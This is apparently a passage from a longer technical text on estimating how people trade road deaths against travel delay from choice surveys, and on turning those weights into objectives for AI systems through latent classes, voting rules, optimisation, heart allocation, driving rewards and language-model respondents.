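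Refusals can be a problem for methods that learn from indecision, such as Flanigan and Si's, which treats "undecided" as a sign that the options are nearly equal. A commuter might decline because both plans seem unacceptable, or because they think nobody should make such a choice, and neither reason implies that the plans are nearly equal. A survey could separate refusal from near-equality by offering "about equal" and "I refuse to choose" as different answers.

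## Combining people whose weights differ

A model with one set of weights can give a trade-off that nobody in the population would choose. If half of the people would accept 12 minutes of delay a day to prevent one death a year and the other half would accept none, the model gives a figure in between. A latent class model allows several groups, each with its own weights, and infers the groups from people's answers. Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus fitted one to the Dutch transport plans in *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021), then used it to build a decision rule for an AI system.

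### How the model finds the groups

The researcher chooses the number of classes. Each class t has a share of the population, s, and its own logit model with its own weights. The probability of all the answers that one person gave is

L = Σ sₜ × Pₜ(answer 1) × Pₜ(answer 2) × … × Pₜ(answer 16),

where the sum runs over the classes. Software looks for the shares and weights that together maximise the sum of ln L over all respondents. One common method starts from a rough guess and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class. It then re-estimates the weights, counting each person partly in every class, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

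The Dutch model has three classes, which differ mainly in whether they focus on tax, safety or time. Suppose a commuter supports the plan that lowers tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths. According to the estimates, 92% of the tax-focused class would support it, compared with 3% of the safety-focused class and 60% of the time-focused class. Given these figures and the class sizes, the commuter has a 46% chance of being tax-focused, 7% of being safety-focused and 47% of being time-focused. If the commuter then opposes a plan that lengthens journeys but improves everything else, the chance of being time-focused rises to 95%.

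Researchers can average such probabilities to see how clearly a model separates people, as *Population preferences for breast cancer screening policies* did in Belarus. They can also predict membership from other information, as *Consumer acceptance of new plant-breeding technologies* did with answers to other survey questions. The Dutch model used only the choices between plans.

### Three kinds of commuter

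Martinho and colleagues called the classes "Financially-driven", "Want-it-all's" and "Efficient". The table gives their weights, with an asterisk on those not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Tax-focused | Safety-focused | Time-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commuters | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Time | −0.12* | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Injuries | −0.21* | −1.92 | −0.75 |
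| Deaths | −0.56* | −1.41 | −0.36* |
| Constant for the present situation | −0.52* | 1.52 | 1.24 |

For the safety-focused class, preventing one death a year is worth (1.41 / 5) / (0.328 / 20) ≈ 17 minutes per working day for every car commuter. For the time-focused class, it is worth (0.36 / 5) / (1.72 / 20) ≈ 0.8 minutes. The single-class rate of 6.1 minutes describes neither class. With 4 million commuters, the two classes' rates equal about 252 million and 12 million hours per death, so even the time-focused rate is about 20 times the official US rate.

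These rates are imprecise. Fieller's method, treating the errors in the weights as uncorrelated, gives a 95% range of 10 to 52 minutes for the safety-focused class and roughly 0 to 1.9 minutes for the time-focused class. These ranges are so far apart that the two groups probably differ, if the model is right. For the tax-focused class, the data show only that its members care about tax. The same division gives about 19 minutes for this class, but that figure is meaningless because the weight on time is less than half its standard error.

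The classes are also small, at about 14, 64 and 21 of the 99 respondents. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* linked its high standard errors to its sample size of 57 and reported that most comparable studies had more than 300 respondents. In the Dutch data, the class shares are also uncertain. The time-focused class could be anywhere from two-thirds to three and a half times the size of the tax-focused class.

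Another doubt concerns the number of classes. Adding a class always improves the fit, so researchers use criteria that penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = k ln N − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of parameters, N the number of answers and ℓ the log-likelihood. Lower is better. It was 1,479 for one class, 1,400 for two, 1,370 for three and 1,361 for four, and might have fallen further with a fifth. Martinho and colleagues chose three because they considered four or more too many to interpret. They also pointed out that the fourth class improved the log-likelihood by less than 4% of the one-class figure, but that cutoff is arbitrary. A fourth class might have split the safety-focused group and changed its 17-minute rate. People may not fall into distinct groups at all. The model mentioned earlier in which every weight varied continuously between commuters had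 a log-likelihood of −585.6, better than the −595.8 for four classes.

Even so, three classes explain the results better than the earlier models did for the four pairs of plans that differed only in time and deaths. The table shows the new predictions alongside the earlier ratios. Each ratio is the odds of support for the slower, safer plan divided by the odds for the faster one.

| Effect of both plans on tax and injuries | Actual | One class | One class, taboo penalty | Three classes |
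|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax, fewer injuries | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Higher tax, fewer injuries | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Lower tax, more injuries | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Higher tax, more injuries | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the third row, most safety-focused commuters oppose both plans because of the injuries, so the time-focused class, which much prefers the faster plan, has more effect on the difference in support. The three-class model should match these answers more closely because its 17 parameters were fitted to them. But each class follows a weighted sum, with no taboo and no interaction between attributes. Some of what looked like an aversion to taboo trade-offs may therefore be disagreement between people.

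### Treating each class as a moral theory

To turn the classes into a decision rule, Martinho and colleagues borrowed an idea from the philosopher William MacAskill about how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Roughly, you score each action under every theory, multiply each score by your credence in the theory, meaning the probability you give to its being correct, and choose the action with the highest total. Kyle Bogosian had proposed this approach for AI systems. The Dutch version replaces each theory with a class and each credence with the share of people in that class:

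V(plan) = Σ sₜ × Vₜ(plan).

Martinho and colleagues call a system that uses this rule "morally uncertain" and one that uses the single-class weights "morally certain". They tested both systems on 5,000 random pairs of policies, in which each attribute could take any value between the two used in the survey. The systems chose differently in 85 pairs (1.7%). In the examples they give, the uncertain system chose the safer policy and the certain system chose the faster one.

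Both systems ranked the 16 original policies in the same order. If keeping the present situation were also an option, both would adopt the same five plans.

There is a simple reason for the similarity. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the three-class rule reduces to

V(plan) = −1.20 × tax − 0.60 × time − 1.43 × injuries − 1.07 × deaths.

The "uncertain" system's exchange rate is 7.1 minutes per death, against 6.1 for the single-class rule. When two policies differ only in time and deaths, the rules can disagree only if the slower policy takes between 6.1 and 7.1 extra minutes for each death it prevents. The system therefore behaves exactly like a certain one with slightly different weights and, despite the paper's title, never declines to choose.

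*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) proves a result that helps to interpret the 85 disagreements. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with one dimension per attribute. The probability that two sets of weights disagree about a random pair of options is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The two Dutch rules are about 2.5 degrees apart, which predicts 70 disagreements in 5,000. The result assumes that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, which is only roughly true of the random Dutch policies.

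So the experiment mainly measured how similar two sets of weights are. The disagreements were also near-ties. In all 85 pairs, each system's scores for the two policies differed by at most about 0.15, and a gap of 0.15 in a logit model means 54% support against 46%. The experiment doesn't show that the commuters agreed with each other. By the same angle formula, the averaged rule would go against the safety-focused class in about 8% of random pairs, the time-focused class in 22% and the tax-focused class in 26%.

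It also doesn't show which system is better. Martinho and colleagues prefer the three-class system, partly because it fits the survey answers better even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But fitting people's choices well doesn't make it right to combine them in a particular way.

### Whether utilities from different classes can be added

The rule adds up utilities that have no common unit. Logit weights are larger when answers are less noisy, so a class that answers more consistently has more influence over the average. If the time-focused commuters had answered twice as consistently, all their weights would have doubled and the averaged rate would have fallen from 7.1 to 4.7 minutes per death, with everyone's own exchange rate unchanged.

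Noise can also affect which class people end up in. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* warns that ordinary latent class models can confuse differences in preferences with differences in consistency. A scale-adjusted model, such as the one in *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, separates the two by giving each person both a preference class and a consistency class. The Dutch model did not make this adjustment.

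Removing the noise would still not reveal how much each person cares. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so preferences alone cannot tell us whether Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. The paper proposes rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, on the grounds that this gives each person or theory an "equal say". Over the 16 Dutch plans, that means dividing each class's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, which changes the averaged rate to 6.4 minutes. The correction is small because the three classes have weights of similar overall size. Equal influence is also an ethical choice, since it gives a person who barely cares about transport policy as much say as someone who cares a great deal.

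Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the problem is worse when researchers see only the share of people who prefer each option. For example, everyone in one town might be indifferent between a slow plan and a fast one, while in another town 40% favour the slow plan by 5 units of utility and 60% favour the fast one by 1.58. A logit model predicts 50% support for each plan in both towns, but average utility favours neither plan in the first town and the slow plan by about one unit in the second. Several answers from each person can help distinguish the towns, because the same people in the second town would keep choosing the slow plan. The Dutch survey has 16 answers from each person, but its utilities still depend on noise.

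Response times might provide some of the missing information, because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average strength of preference in a mixed population. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering, so someone who answers slowly out of care could appear indifferent.

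Treating shares as credences raises a different objection. A view isn't 65% likely to be right just because 65% of commuters hold it. Surveying more cyclists would probably have changed the shares without changing the moral arguments. It is also odd to call a wish for lower car tax a moral theory with a 14% chance of being correct. A designer could avoid this objection by treating the shares as votes, which only have to be counted fairly.

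### Averaging over individuals

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) estimated a separate set of weights for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The visitors gave 18.25 million answers, which trade lives against other lives, not against time. The researchers described each option by 23 features, such as the number of elderly women or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then took the plain average of the visitors' weights, because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models.

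They then checked whether the averaged model chose the same option as a vote among the individual models. It did in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging is therefore a good substitute for voting among those models, but these results don't show that the models represented the visitors well. Each visitor had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few. In their simulations with ten features, models based on 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Later researchers improved predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, which lets each person's model use everyone else's answers.

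Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that many common voting rules would accept the same winner under the averaged model. But by then the averaging has settled the disagreements between people. The researchers call the system's decisions "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equate "credible" with "ethical".

Martinho and colleagues criticise this averaging because it may neglect marginal preferences. Their own rule has the same weakness because it also averages weights, though it uses three sets instead of 1.3 million.

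### Voting

A vote avoids adding up utilities, but the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose 55 of 100 commuters rank three plans fast, middle, slow, and the other 45 rank them middle, slow, fast. In head-to-head votes, the fast plan beats each of the others by 55 to 45. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so the middle plan wins with 145 points to the fast plan's 110. The middle plan is a reasonable compromise, as nobody ranks it last. But if the planner removes the slow plan, which had no chance of winning, the fast plan wins. An official who favours the middle plan could help it by adding the slow plan to the ballot.

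Developers of chatbots use something close to the Borda rule, often without intending to. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores if each response can have its own score. If the model must instead calculate scores from a limited set of features, it can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like training can dilute a large group's strong preferences and smooth away rare but important ones. Developers can choose another rule by changing how they train the model. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) derive training objectives that correspond to several voting rules, including Copeland's, which ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority vote.

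In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tested voting among moral principles instead of people. They scored 51,122 Moral Machine respondents on how well their answers fitted six principles, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who cross legally. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 members. Borda voting appeared to work well on average, but the researchers did not claim it was significantly better than majority voting or letting the largest group decide. They left out virtue ethics because they could not turn it into a formula, and the parliament did not represent people whose views are similarly hard to formalize.

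In the Dutch data, the choice of rule matters far more than the number of classes did in the AI experiment:

| Rule | Minutes per death |
|---|---|
| One class for everyone | 6.1 |
| Average of three classes | 7.1 |
| Average after equalising variance | 6.4 |
| Largest class decides | 17 |
| Random class decides | 17, 0.8 or no reliable rate |

A majority vote in which each class votes as a bloc would give the same 17 minutes as letting the largest class decide. Bloc voting can override most of the individuals it is meant to represent. For example, one of the 16 plans raised tax and travel time but reduced injuries and deaths. The model predicts that 63% of the safety-focused class would support it, so the bloc would adopt it. Only 44% of all commuters supported it in the survey, and the averaged rule would reject it.

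Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* describes another problem with methods that avoid comparing theories directly, including Borda voting, equalised variance and following the theory one finds most likely. In some cases, these methods recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration rates as worse than the opposite choices.

### Protecting minorities

Averaging people's weights gives minorities some influence, but perhaps less than their numbers warrant. Feffer and colleagues study a majority and a minority, and assume that everyone within a group has the same weights. In their model, the minority wins fewer disputes the more its weights differ from the majority's. A minority of 25% wins about 20% of disputes if its weights are at right angles to the majority's, and only 9% if the angle is 150 degrees.

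The two smaller Dutch classes do better than this. By the same geometry, the time-focused class would win about 25% of its disputes with the safety-focused class, which matches its share of their combined membership. The tax-focused class would win 22% of its disputes with the safety-focused class, with 18% of their combined membership. Each small class benefits because the other also pulls the average weights away from those of the largest class.

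These figures depend on people answering honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that when people can report any weights they like, the majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average equal its own true weights. Whenever both sides exaggerate and reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. The Dutch commuters had little reason to exaggerate because their survey choices were hypothetical. If a commuter focused on safety had known that an AI system would use the answers to set national policy, they might have opposed every plan with more deaths, whatever its other effects.

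Taking the median weight for each attribute is harder to manipulate, but with two groups the majority always prevails. Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights gives each group influence in proportion to its size and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. But the result then depends heavily on chance, and drawing a new person for each decision would set conflicting rates for different roads, causing extra delay or deaths.

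Another approach is to aim for a fairer distribution rather than the highest total. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first option. The product makes sense only if zero utility means something comparable for everyone, and a logit model doesn't supply such a zero.

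All these methods protect people with unusual weights, who may not be the people in danger. Both small Dutch classes give deaths less weight than the largest class does, so increasing their influence would probably lead to more deaths. Cyclists could belong to any of the three classes, so protecting them would require a different safeguard, such as the legal cap on individual risk described earlier.

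## Putting the learned weights into an AI system

To direct an AI system with a preference model, a designer uses the model's weighted sum as the system's objective, the score that the system is built to maximise. A program called an optimiser then searches for the policy with the highest score. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as how fast a taxi drives on each kind of road.

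If there are only a few plans, the designer can score them all. A fleet of taxis has too many possible policies to score each one, so designers often search them with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different behaviour in a simulator and shifts towards whatever scores best.

### How optimisation magnifies an error

An optimiser may choose a plan very different from those in the survey, and for such a plan a small error in a weight can matter a great deal. In the Dutch model, the weight is −0.026 for each extra minute of travel a day and −0.158 for each extra death a year. Suppose the commuters' true weight on a minute is −0.032, within the margin of error, and the weight on deaths is exactly right. The table shows scores for three invented plans, leaving out the general preference for the present situation.

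| Plan | Score with learned weights | Score with true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes more, 5 fewer deaths | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 40 minutes more, 9 fewer deaths | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 100 minutes more, 19 fewer deaths | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The optimiser picks the last plan, which the commuters would consider worse than no change. The model overrates the first plan by 0.12 and the last by 0.60, because the error grows with every minute. The survey results would barely reveal this problem, because the questions covered only 20-minute changes, where an error of 0.12 shifts predicted support by at most three percentage points.

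Searching many plans for the one with the highest score also adds bias, because if the scores are slightly wrong, the top plan's score is likely to be too high.

A designer can limit the damage by restricting the optimiser to changes about as large as those in the survey, or by looking for a plan that scores well under many plausible sets of weights. The most direct safeguard is to ask the respondents about the plan the optimiser found. If commuters had to weigh 100 minutes a day against 19 deaths, their answers would probably reveal the error.

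### From 26 people's answers to a heart transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues carried out every step from survey questions to an optimised policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. The current rules sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, then rank them by waiting time within each tier. The country now uses a points system for lungs. Officials asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should count more towards the points.

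Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. People may know that they want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing how many points for blood type would bring that about. The researchers therefore asked about six results of the whole system and used the optimiser to find rules that achieve them. The table shows the range of each measure in the questions and its average weight, with the standard deviation between respondents in brackets.

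| Measure | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 0.37 (0.17) |
| One-year survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 (0.20) |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 (0.09) |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 (0.16) |
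| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 (0.04) |

In one question, the second option had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than the first and 0.7 more years of life per heart. But it also had 95 fewer transplants within a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either option or answer "too close to call". The screen showed national totals beside the averages, whereas the Dutch transport survey had not shown national totals for travel time.

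Each weight covers a measure's full range, so the table also implies exchange rates. One percentage point of survival has a weight of 0.28 / 50 = 0.0056, and one mile has a weight of 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.00004. A point of survival is therefore worth 140 miles per heart. In the question above, a point of survival meant about 50 fewer deaths a year, and the system moved about 3,500 hearts. Preventing one death a year is worth 2.8 extra miles per heart, or roughly 9,800 miles in total. This is only loosely a rate between lives and delay, because a donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a longer journey also puts the organ at risk. The rate is also imprecise, since respondents differed widely in how much they cared about distance.

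The researchers assumed a weighted sum partly to limit the number of questions. They proved that if they assumed only that people never prefer worse results, the number of questions needed to find the best policy could grow exponentially with the number of measures. To test the weighted sum, they asked each person ten more random questions. The person's own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. Most of the misses were near-ties, and counting those where the two options scored within 0.1 of each other as correct raises the 80.0% to 93.6%.

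Thirteen respondents had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models and asked them to predict the ten further answers. The table shows the share they got right.

| Predictor | Answers and explanations only | With the person's weights as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% |
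| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| Weighted sum alone | – | 82.3% |

The weighted sum did better than all three models, even when they could see its prediction. The best model result was only four answers out of 130 behind, which could easily be chance, and at least two of the models are small. Still, the explanations added little information beyond the weights.

The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, so the weights represent people willing to answer about 40. The researchers averaged the weights to get one objective for everyone.

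To find a policy, the researchers first used American transplant records from January to March 2019 to calculate the best possible allocation given advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. When a heart becomes available, the policy adds the network's output for each patient to the years of life the patient is expected to gain, and offers the heart to the patient with the highest total. They compared policies in a simulation of the following nine months.

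| Measure | Current rules | Most years gained first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| One-year waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
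| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The optimised policy reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current rules. These percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point, since adding the same number to every score would change them but not which policy is best. The differences between scores are more informative. The optimised policy scores 0.133 higher than the current rules, and years of life account for 0.37 × (10.10 − 4.53) / 17 = 0.121 of that, or about 91%.

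The survey made less difference to the result than it appears from the headline figures. Giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years, which requires no survey, scores 0.430. Using all six weights adds only 0.011, mostly by giving more hearts to patients from disadvantaged communities. A weight matters only when the available policies differ on that measure. Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but hardly influenced the outcome, because even perfect foresight could improve that survival by only 0.3 points.

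The large gain in years of life also depends on statistical estimates, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. A policy that favours patients with high estimates will tend to select people whose benefit is overestimated, and the simulated gain will include that error. Zilberstein and colleagues fitted the estimates to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the months they used for the test. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the simulated increase from 4.5 to 10.1 years.

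Respondents also judged outcomes far from the ones that the policies produced. The question described above compared survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, while every policy in the simulation had a rate of about 87%. The current rules yield 4.5 years per heart, just below the lowest value in the questions. The researchers chose wide ranges so that the weights would remain useful if medical practice changed, but wide ranges make the assumption of constant weights more important.

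### An objective for automated vehicles

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) builds an objective for automated vehicles from the choices of 89 people at a Dutch university, 78% of them students. Each person saw 24 scenarios and chose one of two vehicle actions, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's age, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental damage.

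The list did not include delay. In an earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) had asked 100 people to rate the relevance of various attributes from 1 to 5. Arrival time averaged 2.0 in life-or-death scenarios and 2.4 in ordinary driving, among the lowest scores. The researchers nevertheless pointed out that people use cars to get somewhere in reasonable time, and that arrival time should be traded off against safety. An objective that omits arrival time does not favour a normal speed over a crawl.

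The objective works in two steps. If one action would cause death or serious injury and the other at most a minor injury, the vehicle takes the less harmful action, whatever the other attributes are. Otherwise, it compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for serious harm and another for minor harm. Gros and colleagues based the first step on a pilot, in which physical harm had dominated people's choices. The main survey couldn't test this step, because none of its questions offered a choice between serious and minor harm.

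Under the learned weights, an action's score falls by 1.15 if it causes a death instead of a serious injury, but by at least 1.24 if it breaks a traffic law, even in a minor way. Other things being equal, the vehicle would therefore choose an action that kills someone legally over one that seriously injures someone and involves a minor traffic offence. The respondents almost certainly did not want this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, while only 13% said the same of legality and 21% said that legality should never count.

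The likely cause is that the researchers estimated 23 numbers from answers to 12 serious scenarios. Many of the estimates were so strongly correlated that the researchers could barely distinguish them using the data, and they later dropped or merged several. Their simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, against 50% for guessing. Agreement between respondents was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

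A sample like this can show that the method is workable and suggest which attributes matter to similar people. It can't supply weights for Dutch roads, because four in five respondents were aged 18 to 24 and only 8% travelled mainly by car. More respondents would reduce chance error but would not separate the effects of attributes that varied together in the 12 scenarios. Gros and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to show people the model's decisions in simulated traffic and the reasons for them. That would be a good way to catch results like the one about traffic offences.

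### How much crash risk an objective accepts

Most researchers who train driving programs set the weights by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a check that works for both hand-set and learned objectives. It compares the total scores, G, of three drives. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it crashes halfway. In the third, it stays parked. The check then finds the probability of success, p, at which the objective is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

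G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose an objective gives 10 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash halfway. Driving then scores at least as well as parking, on average, if the probability p of completing the trip is at least 90 / 100 = 0.9. At that threshold, the car completes nine full trips and one half trip for every crash, or 95 kilometres per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 90 points to about a million.

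Knox and colleagues compared the result with a very lenient standard, the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They reviewed 19 papers, published up to about 2020, on training driving programs by reinforcement learning, and could do the calculation for nine. In seven of the nine, the objective gave a higher score for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked, so driving scored better even if a crash was certain. The strictest of the nine objectives allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the drunk teenagers have. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

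These researchers had probably not decided that so many crashes were acceptable. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their objectives by trial and error until the program drove well. A high crash penalty can hinder this, because a program that still drives badly may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

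They also suggest measuring everything in money, using the official value of a statistical life for deaths. If the designer also priced travel time, the objective would have an explicit exchange rate between lives and delay. The same check could then compare a fast drive with a slow one rather than with a parked car, which is closer to the decision a taxi company faces.

No later paper appears to have repeated the survey of objectives, but hand-set penalties remained common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic collision penalty as "manually defined" and notes that none of the safety standards it considered defines safety in a way designers can use in an objective. It also criticises objectives that score a near miss the same as a safe drive. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty for risky positions relative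 to other vehicles and obstacles.

The check also gives an alarming result for a more recent objective. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores zero, driving has a higher average score on these terms alone, even if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist on 62% of its trips. This calculation is rough because the objective has other terms, and a system can also limit risk by means outside its objective. All these objectives come from research, so they are weak evidence about commercial fleets.

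### Language models as drivers and as respondents

A designer could also skip the weights and let a language model make the decisions. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, tested five models on 13,122 versions of a dilemma in which a driverless car's brakes fail. The car can swerve into a barrier, endangering its passengers, or carry on into a group of pedestrians. The versions covered every combination of group sizes, shares of young people and women, risks of death, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

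The large number of questions yielded little information because the models' answers rarely varied. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o almost every time. A logit model has no finite best weights for a respondent who always gives the same answer, because a larger constant always fits slightly better. Only GPT-4 varied enough for Xu and colleagues to estimate its weights. Its fitted formula still gives less than a 1% chance of saving the passengers when there are four people in each group and the other attributes are at their middle levels.

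The weights also show preferences that a designer might not want. Making all the passengers female instead of male raised the odds of saving them about as much as adding two passengers, and making them all young raised the odds more than adding three. The weight on pedestrians' behaviour is also large, but its labels may be reversed, because the paper's description implies that GPT-4 was more likely to hit people who were crossing legally. The results don't give the rate at which a current model trades lives against delay, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the dilemma trades lives against lives. They still show how a researcher could look for that rate.

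Language models could also stand in for survey respondents, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) fitted logit models to the choices language models made as travel assistants. The larger models gave meaningful values, but for some attributes these differed systematically from human values. *Valuing Time in Silicon* found that GPT-4o hardly distinguished between commuting and business travel, which makes it less suitable as a substitute for commuters in surveys.

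Even recent models can value things very differently from people. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had models vote on a tax to improve water quality, for a household earning $75,000 a year. For an improvement of one level in the local watershed, Claude Sonnet 5's votes implied a value of $1,155 a year and GPT-5.6 Terra's $1,623, while the average for human respondents was $316. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes did not respond reliably to price, so they could not be used to estimate a value. If models overvalued safety in the same way, a survey of them would greatly overstate how much delay people would accept to prevent a death.

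A model's answers can also depend on whether a question describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a risky one. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time when the outcomes were worded as gains and 38% when they were worded as losses. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. Access to four cards with more information cut GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 60 to 66.

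More natural wording doesn't remove the effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found the effect in all seven models it tested on high-stakes advice. The average shift towards risk under loss wording stayed at 0.363 on the study's scale when conversational paraphrases replaced the fixed templates.

Both studies measured attitudes to risk, so a model's rate between lives and delay could be more or less stable than these results suggest. A designer could test this by describing the same plans to the model once by deaths prevented and once by deaths that still occur, then fitting weights to each set of answers. If the two rates differed widely, whoever wrote the prompt would in effect be choosing the rate. Fixed weights would at least give the same answer however an engineer phrased the question.

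## How wording and role change the weights

Even fixed weights depend on how researchers word the survey. Researchers decide whether people answer as drivers or as voters, whether they see deaths or risks, and which plan is presented as the current situation. Some of these decisions shift the rate at which people trade lives against delay by about 10%, and others more than double it.

### Drivers and citizens

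Economists usually estimate the values of safety and travel time from choices between routes. Critics object that people may weigh the two differently when they judge what the government should do. In *Terechte kritiek op MKBA-methodiek* ("Justified criticism of the cost-benefit method"), Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017) describe five of their own choice experiments, which support this objection. People chose between routes as drivers, or between routes or policies as citizens. As citizens, they gave safety considerably more weight relative to travel time than they did as drivers. Using citizens' values in Dutch cost-benefit analyses would therefore have raised the ratings of projects that improve road safety and lowered the ratings of projects that worsen it.

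In *Scrutinizing Consumer-Citizen Duality Towards Safety and Travel Time Trade-offs*, Nisa (2018) repeated the comparison with users of motorbike taxis in Jakarta. In two experiments, participants chose between rides as passengers, and in a third they chose between two speed-limit policies as citizens. The table shows how many minutes they would give up to avoid one traffic casualty a year.

| Role | Attributes in the questions | Minutes per casualty |
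|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Time, deaths, injuries, fare | 5.86 |
| Passenger | Time, deaths, injuries | 12.48 |
| Citizen | Time, deaths, injuries | 16.71 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison of roles because they used the same attributes and levels. Judging a policy instead of choosing a ride raised the rate by 34%, but removing the fare from the passengers' questions raised it by 113%. In a weighted sum, the ratio between two weights shouldn't depend on whether the question includes a third attribute. Passengers who saw no fare may have assumed that the faster ride cost more, or may have paid more attention to the casualties.

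The citizens' rate is also less certain than it looks. The weight on travel time was not statistically significant in Nisa's first model of their answers, and Nisa got a usable ratio only after removing a constant. Role does not always matter. Nisa cites a study by Curtis and McConnell in which people were willing to pay almost the same amount in both roles.

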